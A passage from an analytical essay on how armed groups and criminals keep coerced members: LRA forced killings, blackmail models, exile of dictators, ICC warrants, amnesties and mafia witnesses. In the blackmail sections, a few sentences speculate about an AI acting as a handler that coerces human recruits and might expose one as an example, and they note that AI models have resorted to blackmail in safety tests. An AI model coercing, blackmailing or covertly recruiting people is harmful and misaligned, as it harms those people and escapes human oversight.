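The evidence from Uganda is much better, because researchers could survey hundreds of people whom rebels had abducted. Joseph Kony, a spirit medium, led the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) against the government from 1988, with little support even among his own Acholi people. In 1994 Sudan began giving him weapons and land for bases, and abductions increased. The rebels eventually abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 people, many of them adolescents. Raiding parties of ten to fifteen fighters came to isolated homesteads at night and took almost anyone they found.

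*The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (Beber and Blattman, 2013) draws on interviews with more than 100 former abductees and a survey of 1,360 young people from two northern districts, 688 of whom had been with the LRA. Just over half of the abductees had suffered a severe beating. The rebels had forced 26 per cent to harm or kill a civilian, 23 per cent to desecrate dead bodies, a deep taboo in the region, and 12 per cent to kill a relative or close friend. One man recalled that the rebels told him and 21 other trainees to beat a man to death, then stopped them after two blows each, when the victim was almost dead. Later the trainees had to pinch the dead man's ear and skip over his body.

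Commanders told abductees that the rebels would hunt down anyone who escaped and kill him or his family. They told those who had killed that their home communities would drive them out. Kony could supposedly track runaways by the smell of the holy oil used in their initiation. When the government offered an amnesty, he banned his troops from owning radios, and commanders told anyone who had heard of the offer that it was a trick and the army would kill them.

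The LRA used similar methods after it moved into Congo, where few of its captives spoke Acholi. Kelly, Branham and Decker (2016), in *Abducted children and youth in Lord's Resistance Army*, interviewed 34 people there, including seven formerly abducted children. New captives had to march and rest in silence, and the rebels beat those who talked often to the same person, because they might be planning to escape. Captives had to learn Acholi, and some received new names. When two boys from the Zande people tried to escape, the rebels picked out other Zande boys and made them beat the two to death with sticks. This must have frightened the boys who did it, but it also made them killers of their own people, so it would be hard to tell later whether fear or complicity had kept them there.

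### The choice to stay or run

Beber and Blattman also built a mathematical model of forced recruitment. The rebel leader chooses whether to recruit a child or an adult and whether to use rewards or punishments. The recruit then decides how hard to try. Like an employer who cannot watch his workers, the leader sees only whether the task succeeded. A recruit will stay only if staying looks better than his outside option, which is what he expects if he leaves. Slave owners could make that option worse by getting the state to return runaways. A rebel leader usually can't do this, but he can change what recruits believe will happen to them if they leave.

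Invented figures can illustrate how a forced killing might work in such a model. Suppose a boy values life at home at 10 and life with the rebels at 2, and has an even chance of surviving an escape. If death counts as zero, running is worth 5 on average, so he runs. Now suppose the rebels make him kill a neighbour and convince him that his village will shun him for it, which cuts the value of home to 3. Running is then worth 1.5, less than the 2 he gets by staying, so he stays. The village may in fact take him back, and if he learns this, he will again want to run.

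Children usually fight less well than adults, so a leader in the basic version of the model never prefers them. He prefers them only if the model also assumes that they are easier to indoctrinate, have worse prospects outside the group, or are easier to mislead about those prospects. In the model, indoctrinated recruits mind fighting less because they have come to share the leader's aims. Punishment is more attractive to a leader when it does him little harm. Kony, for example, had almost no civilian support to lose, and his Sudanese sponsors did not object to his methods. In a sample of 40 African rebel groups, those with money from a foreign government were about 40 percentage points more likely to recruit children by force. The data are rough because researchers had to piece together the practices of small and obscure groups from reports and expert opinion.

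### From forced violence to loyalty

An armed group that holds its recruits by fear has to use some of its people as guards. In *Membership matters*, Gates (2017) tries to explain why rebel groups that recruit by force keep their members as well as volunteer groups do, or better. He writes that a recruit may merely comply, may learn to play the role of a fighter competently without believing in it, or may adopt the group's norms and come to want what it wants. Gates argues that this third outcome is the effective one for keeping members, and that groups keep the most members when several mechanisms work together. He illustrates the argument with the LRA and with armed groups in Sierra Leone, Nepal and Liberia.

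One former LRA captive described passing through something like these stages. He told Beber and Blattman that he spied for the rebels to survive, but that for a time he "forgot the survival and became a part of them", abducting and stealing just as they did.

Littman and Paluck see violence itself as central to such changes. In what they call the cycle of violence, people who identify with a violent group are more willing to hurt others for it, and hurting others makes them identify with it more. The cycle can start at either point, so a captive who feels nothing for the group could come to identify with it after being forced to kill. Littman's surveys in Liberia and Uganda fit this, especially the finding that captives whom the LRA had forced to harm relatives and friends identified more strongly with the group.

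The group also makes violence easier to bear. Littman and Paluck describe a version of the insect-killing experiment in which participants felt less distress when other people had also agreed to kill. They also cite a study of players who changed sides in a live-action game of tag and in professional basketball. A player's aggression against the old team was the strongest predictor of commitment to the new one. The LRA's practice of making recruits attack their own families seems similar, but I would not put much weight on the comparison, because aggression in a game is so different from murder.

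Close bonds can also come before the violence. *Deviant Cohesion and Unauthorized Atrocities* uses archives and a survey of American veterans to study why soldiers in Vietnam mutilated enemies against orders. They did it mostly to avenge comrades or enemy atrocities, and the wish for revenge was stronger in units with close friendships. Whether they acted on it depended on discipline. So in the Liberian survey, which found that violent soldiers were the most attached to their units, the attachment could have led to the violence. Littman and Paluck's theory allows for this, but it makes the survey result harder to interpret. This is less of a problem for the evidence from forced killings in Uganda, because the captives did not choose to kill.

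Some fighters also come to like violence. *Growing up in armed groups*, a study of child soldiers in Congo, cites interviews in which former recruits said violence frightened them at first, then seemed normal, and finally became exciting. That excitement could keep a person fighting without making him loyal to any group, since he might find it just as easily in another militia.

### Group rape as a means of bonding

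The political scientist Dara Cohen (2013) proposed that rape can serve a similar purpose in groups of strangers. Littman and Paluck summarise her study of all 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009, and her interviews and surveys in Sierra Leone. She found that armed groups that recruited by force were much more likely to commit rape than groups of volunteers. Cohen argues that gang rape creates a bond among abducted fighters, who do not know or trust each other and have no shared cause. On this account, fighters commit the violence partly to show each other that they are tough and belong to the group.

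Forced recruitment and rape could go together even if rape did nothing for cohesion. In Beber and Blattman's model, leaders coerce recruits when they do not depend on civilians' goodwill. Such leaders also have little reason to stop their men from raping civilians. Cohen's comparison across wars covers what groups did, so it does not show whether individual fighters who took part in gang rape stayed longer than those who did not. The interviews from Congo describe a different use of sexual violence in the LRA, where commanders gave abducted girls to fighters as "wives" and a boy could earn one by proving himself as a soldier. This ties a fighter to the group with a reward he loses if he leaves.

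### How many came home

Forced crimes do not seem to have bound most of the LRA's captives permanently. Beber and Blattman estimate that about 82 per cent eventually escaped and survived, fewer than 1 per cent were still with the rebels, and the rest had presumably died. About 99 per cent of the survivors had therefore come home.

These figures make the LRA's hold look weaker than it was, because they include people whom the rebels took for a few hours to carry loot. The rebels released 15 per cent of abductees within two weeks, often because they were too young or too old to be useful. The average abduction lasted about nine months, and the longest in the survey lasted ten years. A survey of returned abductees also leaves out the dead, who numbered at least 10,000 by these estimates. Some died trying to escape, but others died fighting for Kony and may have been among his most loyal followers.

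Still, most of those who got out escaped on their own, even though they had seen what happened to people who were caught. Excluding those the rebels released, 61 per cent ran away at night or while scavenging, 32 per cent fled during a battle, and the Ugandan army rescued only 7 per cent.

Many of them had also been loyal. Of all the abductees surveyed, 31 per cent said they had at some point felt allegiance to the LRA or to Kony, and 11 per cent had at some point wanted to stay. Among those held for more than two months, the figures were 63 and 26 per cent. The true figures may be higher, because people who have come home have reasons to play down their former loyalty. All the respondents had left by the time they were surveyed. This is a problem for any theory that explains staying by identification alone, since a captive can feel part of a group and later run away from it.

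So many departures are harder to reconcile with Gates's claim about retention, but the two may not conflict. He compares groups that use force with groups of volunteers, and volunteers also desert. An army can eventually lose most of its captives even if it keeps them as well as its rivals keep their volunteers.

Long-term captives often described a moment when they stopped believing. One grew up and noticed that Kony's predictions were false and that everyone abducted before him had escaped. Another saw that the loot went to the leaders. A third believed in victory until he watched the rebels kill many civilians and fight on without success. The group's crimes, along with its failures, helped make him leave.

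### Whether having killed kept people there

Littman and Paluck predict that members who commit a lot of violence will stay longer, but they leave this for future research to test. Beber and Blattman compare people abducted at different ages, so their results do not settle it either. Comparing how long killers and non-killers stayed would be misleading, because someone held for two years has had far more opportunities to kill than someone held for two weeks, so the long stay could explain the killing.

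Age would also distort the comparison. The rebels were more likely to make younger captives kill relatives and friends, and younger captives also stayed longer, so captives who had killed would tend to stay longer even if killing had no effect. A fair test would take captives of the same age, abducted in the same year, and compare those forced to kill in their first days with those who were not. Littman's evidence that the LRA chose almost at random whom to force to harm relatives suggests such a test is possible.

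For now, the return figures put only a loose limit on how well these crimes keep recruits from leaving. Everyone in Beber and Blattman's survey had come home, including the 12 per cent who had killed a relative or close friend, so even the worst crimes did not keep everyone who committed them in the group. But they may have delayed many departures by months or years, which may be enough for a commander who needs fighters this season.

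Age at capture is the best-documented influence on how long people stayed. Beber and Blattman found that abduction was close to random after accounting for place and year of birth, so differences between younger and older captives are unlikely to reflect who wanted to join.

| Beber and Blattman's survey of LRA abductees | Taken at age 11 to 13 | Taken at age 24 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time with the rebels | about 12 months | 4.5 months |
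| Felt allegiance at some point | 34% | 22% |
| Planned their escape | 49% | 61% |
| Knew where they were when they escaped | 38% | 49% |

A former bodyguard said that Kony used young soldiers "because the adults always escaped". Children stayed partly because they believed what the rebels told them. A long-term captive explained that a child of twelve will accept any promise, whereas an adult can see that the rebels will not overthrow the government. Children were also less likely to know where they were, and a servant of Kony's said they did not know how to escape. The gap in allegiance between younger and older recruits is small compared with the gap in time spent with the rebels, which suggests that belief was only part of the reason the youngest stayed so long.

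Fear of the commanders probably did much to keep captives of every age from leaving. The rebels tied up more than half of new captives in their first days, led them on confusing routes and took them to bases in Sudan, from which escape was nearly impossible. Many people left at night or in the confusion of a battle, which suggests they had been waiting for a chance. These conditions are enough to explain why captives stayed, even if they felt no guilt or loyalty.

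Fear of the home community is the reason for staying most closely tied to having killed. Beber and Blattman think forced killings bound recruits mainly by making them expect their families and neighbours to reject them. They also say commanders falsely claimed that anyone who went home would face only punishment, death or exile. But the fear had some basis. In Congo, one person described returned children as troubled and mean, and said they did not play with others. The LRA could exaggerate this danger because it controlled nearly everything its captives heard. A recruit who lives at home and has a telephone is much harder to mislead about what his neighbours think.

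One young man abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) told Beber and Blattman that he decided to escape partly because he "had not gone on my own but had been abducted". He could blame the rebels for making him one of them, which gave him a way to think about going home. Someone who volunteered and chose his own crime does not have that excuse, so the LRA's high rate of return may make leaving look easier than it would be for him.

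## Fear of punishment and blackmail over past acts

Fear of punishment can keep someone from defecting even if he has lost faith in the cause and cares nothing for his comrades. But this fear depends on what he expects to happen to him, so a single piece of news can end it. Joseph Kony presumably banned radios because fighters who heard about Uganda's amnesty might have believed the offer and gone home.

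### What a past crime adds to the cost of leaving

A simple model shows when this fear keeps an ally in place. Let S be the value to him of staying and B the value of life outside, leaving punishment aside in both cases. R is the retaliation he expects from the group if he leaves, such as a beating. F is the penalty for his past crimes, and pL and pS are his chances of suffering it if he leaves and if he stays. Leaving is worth B − R − pL × F to him and staying is worth S − pS × F, so he leaves when

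B − S − R > (pL − pS) × F.

The left side is how much better off he would be outside if he had no crimes to answer for, and the right side is how much worse off his crimes would make him if he left.

Suppose F is 10. An arsonist thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of going to prison if he leaves, because he would lose the friends who hide him, so pL is 0.8. If he stays, he expects the same risk if the cause loses and none if it wins. He gives it a three-in-eight chance of losing, so pS is 0.3. His crimes then count 5 against leaving. Once defeat looks certain, pS rises to 0.8 and his crimes no longer count against leaving. If the government then promises immunity to anyone who leaves, and he believes it enough to lower pL to 0.1, his crimes count 7 in favour of leaving.

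| Situation | pL | pS | Crimes add to the cost of leaving | Ally who would otherwise gain 2 by leaving | Ally who would otherwise lose 4 by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cause may still win | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 | Stays | Stays |
| The cause is losing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Leaves | Stays |
| The cause is losing and leavers get immunity | 0.1 | 0.8 | −7 | Leaves | Leaves |

Fear of punishment for a past crime therefore keeps an ally from defecting only while defecting makes punishment more likely. If the ally is equally likely to be punished either way, a more serious crime doesn't help the handler, because the larger F is multiplied by a difference in probability of zero.

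The model also implies that past crimes deter some kinds of defection much more than others. A courier who stops answering messages may be no easier for the police to find than before, so his crimes give him little reason to carry on. If he goes to the police without a deal, his chance of punishment may rise from 30 per cent to nearly 100. Fear of prison should therefore deter allies mainly from confessing and giving evidence, rather than from quitting, unless the group protects its members or the handler threatens to report anyone who quits.

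Departures can also lead to more departures. When enough people leave, defeat becomes more likely, which raises pS for everyone who remains and makes their past crimes less of a reason to stay.

### When the penalty cannot rise

A man who faces life imprisonment for one murder cannot serve a second life sentence for another. The law can still deter him by making him more likely to be caught, but the size of the penalty no longer gives him a reason to stop. He may even have a reason to kill a witness, since that lowers his chance of conviction and adds nothing to his sentence.

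A handler can therefore raise F as much with one very serious crime as with ten, though further crimes may leave more evidence behind. A recruit who already faces the maximum punishment is also easier to use for violence, because he risks little more by agreeing. If the authorities want him to stop, they need to keep the punishment he faces now lower than the one he would face after another killing.

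### Incriminating knowledge as a hostage

Criminals have trouble trusting each other because they can't take a broken promise to court. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described an extreme case, in which a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner and the prisoner would like to promise not to go to the police, but neither can make the promise believable. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, "to create the bond that will ensure his silence".

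Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, treat compromising information as a kind of hostage. If two embezzlers each hold proof of the other's thefts, each can ruin the other, so each can trust the other to keep quiet. Criminals have also used people as hostages. A Calabrian mafioso testified that his organisation and its Colombian cocaine suppliers exchanged members, who guaranteed the deals with their lives. Compromising information is easier to store and hide than a person, and it puts the one who made the promise at risk instead of his relatives. The police or an angry spouse will also carry out the punishment, without knowing that they are enforcing a criminal bargain.

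When a gang makes a newcomer commit a crime, it may gain a hold over him without giving him one over the gang. A person working for an AI could be in the same position. He has much less to threaten the AI with if he doesn't know that his handler is an AI, or where it runs. But if he has messages that would get it shut down, both have something to lose.

Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the two-sided version on 186 students in Bologna, using a game modelled on a robbery. Two players each chose whether to take part. If either stayed out, both got €4.50. If both took part, a coin toss put one in charge of the money. That player could share it, giving each €6.50, or run off with €8.50 and leave the other with a €1 loss. A player who expected the other to run off did better to stay out, since an even chance of gaining €8.50 or losing €1 is worth only €3.75.

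After eight rounds, the researchers labelled the 94 students who had chosen to run off at least three times "hawks" and the others "doves". In later rounds, players saw each other's labels, either automatically or if the players chose to reveal them. In some groups, a player could then pay 50 cents to take €4 from a partner exposed as a hawk. Hawks mostly cheated each other without this penalty but cooperated more when it was available. In groups with the penalty, two hawks who had both chosen to reveal their labels cooperated about as often as doves did.

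Few hawks took advantage of this. They revealed their labels less often when a partner could punish them than when revealing was harmless, so most either missed the benefit or were too frightened to seek it. The students also had nothing worse to hide than selfish play in a game. The experiment did not test the case most like a recruit's, in which someone commits an offence to give others a hold over him.

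The threat of exposure binds accomplices best when the authorities reliably punish offenders after a tip-off but rarely find them without one. If the police are likely to identify an arsonist anyway, his partner's silence does little to protect him. The threat also doesn't work on people whom nobody will punish. For example, no German authority was going to prosecute SS doctors for experiments that Himmler had ordered. Their crimes could be held over them only if Germany lost, so during the war "blood cement" would have had to work mainly through fear of defeat or through the psychological effects of killing.

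### Blackmail and its limits

A handler can use the same knowledge to demand more work, for example by threatening to send the police a video of the fire a courier set unless he sets another one. In the model, the threat raises pL, because the courier could otherwise have dropped out unnoticed. Handlers have blackmailed saboteurs recruited online, and AI models have resorted to blackmail in safety tests.

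If the handler exposes the courier, he loses his hold over him. Once the police have the video, the courier has no reason to obey and may tell them about every job he did in return for a shorter sentence. Gambetta and Przepiorka's game has a small version of this problem, because a purely selfish hawk would never spend 50 cents to punish a partner after the money had been divided. The threat works only if the victim thinks the other player is vindictive or has something else to gain.

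A handler with many recruits has something to gain from exposing one of them, because the others may hear what happened and obey. An anonymous handler abroad also loses less from a courier's confession than a local gang leader would. So an AI running thousands of recruits under false names might lose little by exposing one of them as an example, provided that it could replace him.

Victims also have little reason to trust a blackmailer's promise of silence. As Gambetta and Przepiorka note, someone who hands back compromising evidence may have kept a copy. Suppose the courier puts his chance of punishment at 90 per cent if he refuses and 20 per cent if he obeys. With F at 10, the threat is worth 7 to the handler. If the courier comes to think that the handler will probably expose him eventually, and raises his estimate for obeying to 70 per cent, the threat is worth only 2. Repeated demands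 may lead him to think this, and each new crime gives the handler more to expose.

The authorities can weaken the threat by making exposure less harmful. If they promise to treat the fire leniently, so that F falls from 10 to 1, the original threat is worth 0.7 instead of 7. Real amnesties and leniency programmes have a mixed record. For the promise to work, the courier has to believe the authorities more than he fears the handler, but he doesn't have to forgive himself or change his mind about the cause.

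Official forgiveness has less effect when a blackmail victim fears someone other than the state. A prosecutor cannot promise a married official that his wife will overlook an affair, or a young man that his neighbours will speak to him again. A handler who expects an amnesty might therefore prefer to blackmail people over shameful but legal secrets.

### Rulers with nowhere safe to go

Researchers can test the model on dictators, because they can observe when a dictator leaves and have some idea of what he has done. Idi Amin, who was responsible for the deaths of several hundred thousand Ugandans, fled when his enemies closed in on the capital in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia. In 2011 several states offered Muammar Gaddafi sanctuary, but he stayed in Libya and fought until he was killed.

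The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric thinks that the danger of prosecution abroad explains much of the change. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former ruler, for crimes committed under his regime, and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, Krcmaric's summary of his study for OpenGlobalRights, reports that before 1998 leaders who had presided over mass atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders, and that since then they have been about six times less likely to do so. In the model's terms, the risk of prosecution in exile was once near zero for everyone, and it rose only for leaders who could be charged with such crimes.

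In *The Price of Justice*, an early version of the research, Krcmaric (2014) followed the world's leaders from 1960 to 2010 and counted a leader as culpable once the state had deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants in a sustained campaign during his rule. Culpable leaders were no less likely than others to go into exile between the end of the Cold War and Pinochet's arrest, so the end of the Cold War does not explain the change. A separate test, which did not assume any particular date, placed the sharpest break in their rate of exile at 1997.

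The same paper reports that civil wars after 1998 lasted longer when a culpable leader was in power. Its estimate implies that on any given day such a war was about half as likely to end as one under a leader who was not culpable. This evidence is weaker than the result on exile. Culpable leaders' wars also seemed to last somewhat longer before 1998, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the estimates for the two periods are too imprecise to show that the effect grew. The exile estimates for the two periods differ by more than chance would easily produce, but exile is so rare that a few cases could affect them considerably.

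Charles Taylor's case shows why a promise of safety may not persuade. Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria, whose president said he would not hand Taylor to an international court. Human rights groups and Western governments then pressed Nigeria to give him up, and George W. Bush refused to meet its president until Taylor was in custody. Nigeria surrendered him in 2006, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Other rulers offered refuge would then have to consider whether their hosts would still want to protect them three years later, when they had nothing left to offer.

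The political scientist Michael Gilligan's earlier model, which Krcmaric discusses, predicts instead that the court does not keep dictators in office, because those who would have fled anyway can surrender to it and other states can refuse them asylum. Krcmaric replies that this assumes a host suffers no harm from sheltering a wanted leader, and that no head of state had ever surrendered voluntarily to an international tribunal, at least as of 2014. Bashar al-Assad fits Krcmaric's argument less well. Krcmaric named him among the rulers clinging to power, but Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024, so even a notorious ruler may leave if he has a host strong enough to ignore foreign pressure.

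### Prosecutions in neighbouring countries

A ruler may also learn from neighbouring countries what could happen to him if he leaves power. Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011), in *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?*, found that dictatorships were less likely to become democracies when their neighbours prosecuted former officials, but only where power centred on one man. Their published article, *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015), reports the same pattern.

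The explanation fits the model well. A ruler backed by a strong party or army can expect it to protect him after he steps down, which keeps pL low. A personal dictator usually has no such institution. Escriba-Folch and Wright also found no link between neighbours' prosecutions and the replacement of one dictatorship by another, as we would expect if courts usually punish dictators only after a country democratizes. But personal dictatorships differ from other regimes in many ways, and the result shows only an average tendency.

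Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (2017) describes research by Monika Nalepa and Emilia Powell, who concluded that a ruler guilty of abuses has almost no chance of resigning when the International Criminal Court (ICC) is strong. When the court is weaker, its effect may depend on how many abuses the opposition has committed. One possible reason is that opponents with crimes of their own would be reluctant to invite investigators, which would make them safer successors for the ruler. A strong court would remove that safety because it could pursue either side without a tip-off.

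These studies concern people who command armies and can avoid trial for as long as they hold power. A courier who lives where the police can arrest him lacks that protection. Staying lowers his risk of punishment much less, so fear of punishment for past crimes should give him less reason to stay.

### International warrants during civil wars

Rebel commanders are somewhat more like ordinary recruits, because the government is already trying to catch them. In Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, the political scientist Alyssa Prorok summarises her study of wars in 48 countries during the court's first 11 years. She found no evidence that the court's involvement helped to end the wars, and found that it made them longer when leaders expected little punishment at home.

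The ICC made little difference when leaders already expected punishment at home. Domestic enemies may torture or execute a defeated leader, whereas the ICC has no death penalty and gives defendants a fair trial, so the prospect of prosecution there adds little to what such a leader already fears. The same reasoning explains why adding years to a maximum sentence has no effect, and Prorok's result is some evidence that people weigh threats this way. The result also weakens the objection that the court tends to intervene in wars that would have been long anyway, since that alone would not explain why the effect depends on the risk of punishment at home.

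Uganda's president offered Kony an amnesty in 2006, but an ICC spokesperson said that Uganda was obliged to help arrest the men the court wanted. Kony did not appear at the signing of a peace agreement in April 2008. According to reports cited in *The Narrowing Path* (Kim, 2024), he had consulted lawyers and realised that an amnesty would not protect him from the court. The government's offer gave his captives a reason to leave, since they could go home, but he could not and so had a reason to keep fighting. Mediators still face this problem because they may need the agreement of people accused of war crimes, according to JURIST's *Accountability Is Deferred Rather Than Delivered* (2026).

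An International Criminal Court (ICC) warrant can also give a commander a way to leave. Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel leader, walked into the American embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to go to the ICC. Just Security reports that fighting within his movement, M23, had probably put his life in danger. Ali Kushayb, a militia leader in Darfur, surrendered in 2020 after his protector, President Omar al-Bashir, lost power. The timing suggests that both men saw a trial abroad as safer than staying, though their motives are partly guesswork.

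*Justice v. The Terminator*, by Jo, Simmons and Park, examined how warrants affected the killing of civilians. Over about a year, groups with a warrant killed roughly five fewer civilians a month than similar groups without one if their outside support was weak, and about two more if it was strong. The comparison includes only five groups with warrants, so one unusual war could change the result. A separate analysis of M23, which had Rwandan backing, estimated about 20 extra deaths a month between the 2012 warrant against Ntaganda and his surrender.

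Warrants seem to restrain groups that have trouble protecting themselves and may provoke those that feel secure, though a group can kill fewer civilians without leaving the war. Jo and colleagues also found that foreign support fell after warrants were issued, but they could test this on only two groups. If this is right, a threat of prosecution might be more effective if the authorities first cut off whoever shelters the offender.

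The threat of punishment may also be worth keeping even if it prolongs some wars. Prorok cites several studies in which ICC involvement reduced atrocities by rebels more than those by governments. OpenGlobalRights calls the conflict between these effects a "justice dilemma". The prospect of punishment discourages people from committing crimes but also discourages those who have already committed them from giving up.

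Kim found that rebel leaders implicated in serious abuses were more likely to go into exile when international justice had a stronger hold on their home country, through its own laws and treaties or through ICC involvement. This seems at first to contradict Krcmaric's finding, but the difference probably comes from where presidents and rebels face danger. A president is safest at home while he controls the army, but a rebel whose government can no longer offer him a reliable amnesty may be safer abroad. Kim also found that these rebel leaders chose countries where they were less likely to face prosecution, which left them with fewer places to go.

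Rebel leaders who go into exile do not necessarily give up the cause. Of the 434 rebel leaders in Kim's data, 93 went into exile at least once after their war began, and some continued to give orders from abroad. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar led his Afghan faction from abroad for 22 years.

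## Amnesties, leniency and other offers to people who have committed crimes

Governments that want guilty people to change sides usually offer to punish them less. Some offer leniency, meaning a reduced penalty or none, to an offender who defects in the strong sense by confessing and helping to convict others. Others offer an amnesty to everyone who took part in a rebellion and usually ask them only to stop fighting, so the two offers attract different people.

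### Mafia witnesses in Italy

For most of the twentieth century, hardly any member of the Sicilian Mafia would testify against it. In 1969 prosecutors tried 64 men from the town of Corleone over a feud that had caused more than 50 murders, and the court acquitted them all. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2013), in *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime*, describe how this changed in the 1980s, when Tommaso Buscetta, a prominent mafioso, began talking to the judge Giovanni Falcone. Buscetta's rivals in the Mafia had already killed two of his sons, so he had little reason to protect them. His evidence helped to convict 360 of the 474 defendants at a mass trial in Palermo that ended in 1987.

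Few others followed him until 1991, when Italy promised members of Mafia-type groups a full or partial amnesty for information that led to further prosecutions or exposed corrupt officials. It also raised the penalties for members who kept quiet and set up a witness protection programme. More than a thousand mafiosi have since cooperated.

Most mafia members who accepted the offer came forward only once they were under investigation. Several of the most powerful bosses never did, even when facing multiple life sentences, and said they were protecting their status as men of honour. The offer also attracted few members of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, who made up only 95 of the 833 former mafia members in the protection programme in 2008. The 'Ndrangheta recruits through blood relationships, so a witness may have to testify against his brothers and cousins.

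Acconcia and colleagues also found more witnesses in places and years with fewer acquittals in Mafia trials. The model of leaving would predict this, since a man who expects to be convicted anyway loses less by confessing. But the witnesses could also have reduced acquittals by helping prosecutors win convictions.

Mafia murders fell from 719 in 1991 to 119 in 2007, while bank robberies did not fall after the new law. Murders followed much the same course in four provinces with separate criminal groups, so the end of a single Mafia war cannot explain the decline. But the government's response to the Mafia's murders of Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in 1992 may also have contributed, since it sent soldiers to Sicily and isolated bosses in prison. Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that prosecutors may have pressed for the law because they could see that many members were ready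 to defect. The witnesses clearly helped to convict people, but it is much less certain how much of the fall in murders they caused.

### Why accomplices race to confess

Firms that secretly agree to fix prices also depend on each other's silence. Since 1993 the United States has given automatic immunity to the first firm that confesses before an investigation begins, while the others face full penalties.

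An example shows why it matters that only the first firm to confess escapes a fine. Suppose two firms are fixing prices. If both keep quiet, the arrangement is worth 10 to each, allowing for the risk of being caught. If only one confesses, the other pays a fine of 100. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each firm's expected fine is 50.

| What the firm does | Value to it if its rival keeps quiet | Value to it if its rival confesses |
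|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 10 | −100 |
| Confesses, when only the first to confess escapes the fine | 0 | −50 |
| Confesses, when everyone who confesses pays half the fine | −50 | −50 |

A firm that fully trusts its rival keeps quiet, because 10 is better than 0. But if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the rival will confess, it does better by confessing. If everyone who confessed paid half the fine, the firm would keep quiet unless it put that chance above about 55 per cent. The rival is making the same calculation, so a manager who doesn't want to confess may do so because he suspects the other manager is nervous.

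The same fear can affect members of a gang. In Acconcia and colleagues' model of a criminal organisation, adding a second subordinate made each more willing to talk, in case the other did so first. The state could then offer a smaller reward, unless it needed evidence from both to convict the boss. This pressure depends on accomplices knowing enough to convict each other, so it doesn't apply to a courier who has dealt only with an anonymous handler.

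Whether leniency reduces price fixing is hard to test because investigators can count only the cartels they discover. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore tested predictions about how discoveries change over time. If leniency exposes cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters firms from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, since fewer cartels would be left to find. American cases over 20 years were consistent with both effects. Steffen Brenner (2009) found that a European programme begun in 1996 brought in information, but found no sign that it made price fixing harder. That programme gave firms less certainty of immunity than the American one.

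### Uganda's amnesty

Uganda offered rebels an amnesty in 2000, while the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) and several other groups were still fighting. The *Amnesty Act* (2000), published by the Uganda Legal Information Institute (ULII), covers any Ugandan who has fought the government since January 1986, helped those who did, or committed any other crime to further a rebellion. Rebels must report to an authority such as a soldier, a magistrate or a religious leader, give up the rebellion and hand over any weapons. In return, they receive a certificate and the state cannot punish them. They do not have to confess to anything or name anyone.

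Uganda's amnesty commission has accepted more than 28,340 people, including 13,605 from the LRA, according to Atwiine (2026), in *Over 28,340 Former Insurgents Granted Amnesty Since 2000*. Most of the LRA members had come in by May 2012, when the total was 12,971, according to Agger (2012), in *The End of Amnesty in Uganda*. Fewer than 650 have followed in the nearly 14 years since. By 2012 the LRA had only about 300 armed fighters left.

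These totals include everyone who used the amnesty, whether or not it persuaded them to leave. Most of the LRA's members were captives, and many had escaped before the law existed. Some former fighters did tell Agger that the promise of protection made them decide to leave.

Life after the amnesty has been harder than the offer implied. The commission has given 24,003 people household goods and garden tools to help them start again. Another 4,337 are still waiting, according to *Amnesty Commission Faces Reintegration Backlog, Appeals to Fighters Still at Large* (Atwiine, 2026). The commission's chairman also said neighbours still stigmatise people who return, especially women and children.

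### Messages on the radio

After 2008 the LRA broke into small groups in remote parts of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. Local radio stations told the fighters how to surrender and what the amnesty promised. On air, parents asked their children to come home, and people who had already left described how they were living. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) measured whether the broadcasts worked.

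Aid groups may have built radio stations where the LRA was most active or already falling apart, so comparing areas with and without radio could have been misleading. Armand and colleagues instead divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and calculated how well each one received the broadcasts. A hill can block the signal to one valley while another valley at the same distance from the mast receives it clearly. Because rebels might prefer hilly country for other reasons, they also followed each square over time, as stations opened or put up stronger antennas. They used places where broadcasts from several stations overlapped to study the effect of hearing more messages. As a check, they put imaginary stations at random points on the map and found that these had no effect.

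The American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that the broadcasts accounted for 297 of the 2,073 returns recorded between 2008 and 2015, or about one in seven. They also prevented roughly 1,151 deaths. An earlier draft, *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2018), attributed 520 returns to the broadcasts, so the figure depends a good deal on the method. On either estimate, most of those who returned would have done so without the radio.

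The draft also describes a survey of former fighters in Congo, 67 per cent of whom said the broadcasts had influenced their decision. Many of them had probably wanted to leave already and found the messages encouraging. A few minutes of broadcasting a day had almost no effect on returns, while more than an hour raised them by about 6 per cent.

The messages worked better when cotton prices were high. Small farmers grow cotton, so civilian life may have looked more attractive at those times. High groundnut oil prices had the opposite effect, and Armand and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. The broadcasts also harmed civilians, because LRA groups that had lost members looted more to survive.

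### Former Boko Haram fighters in Nigeria

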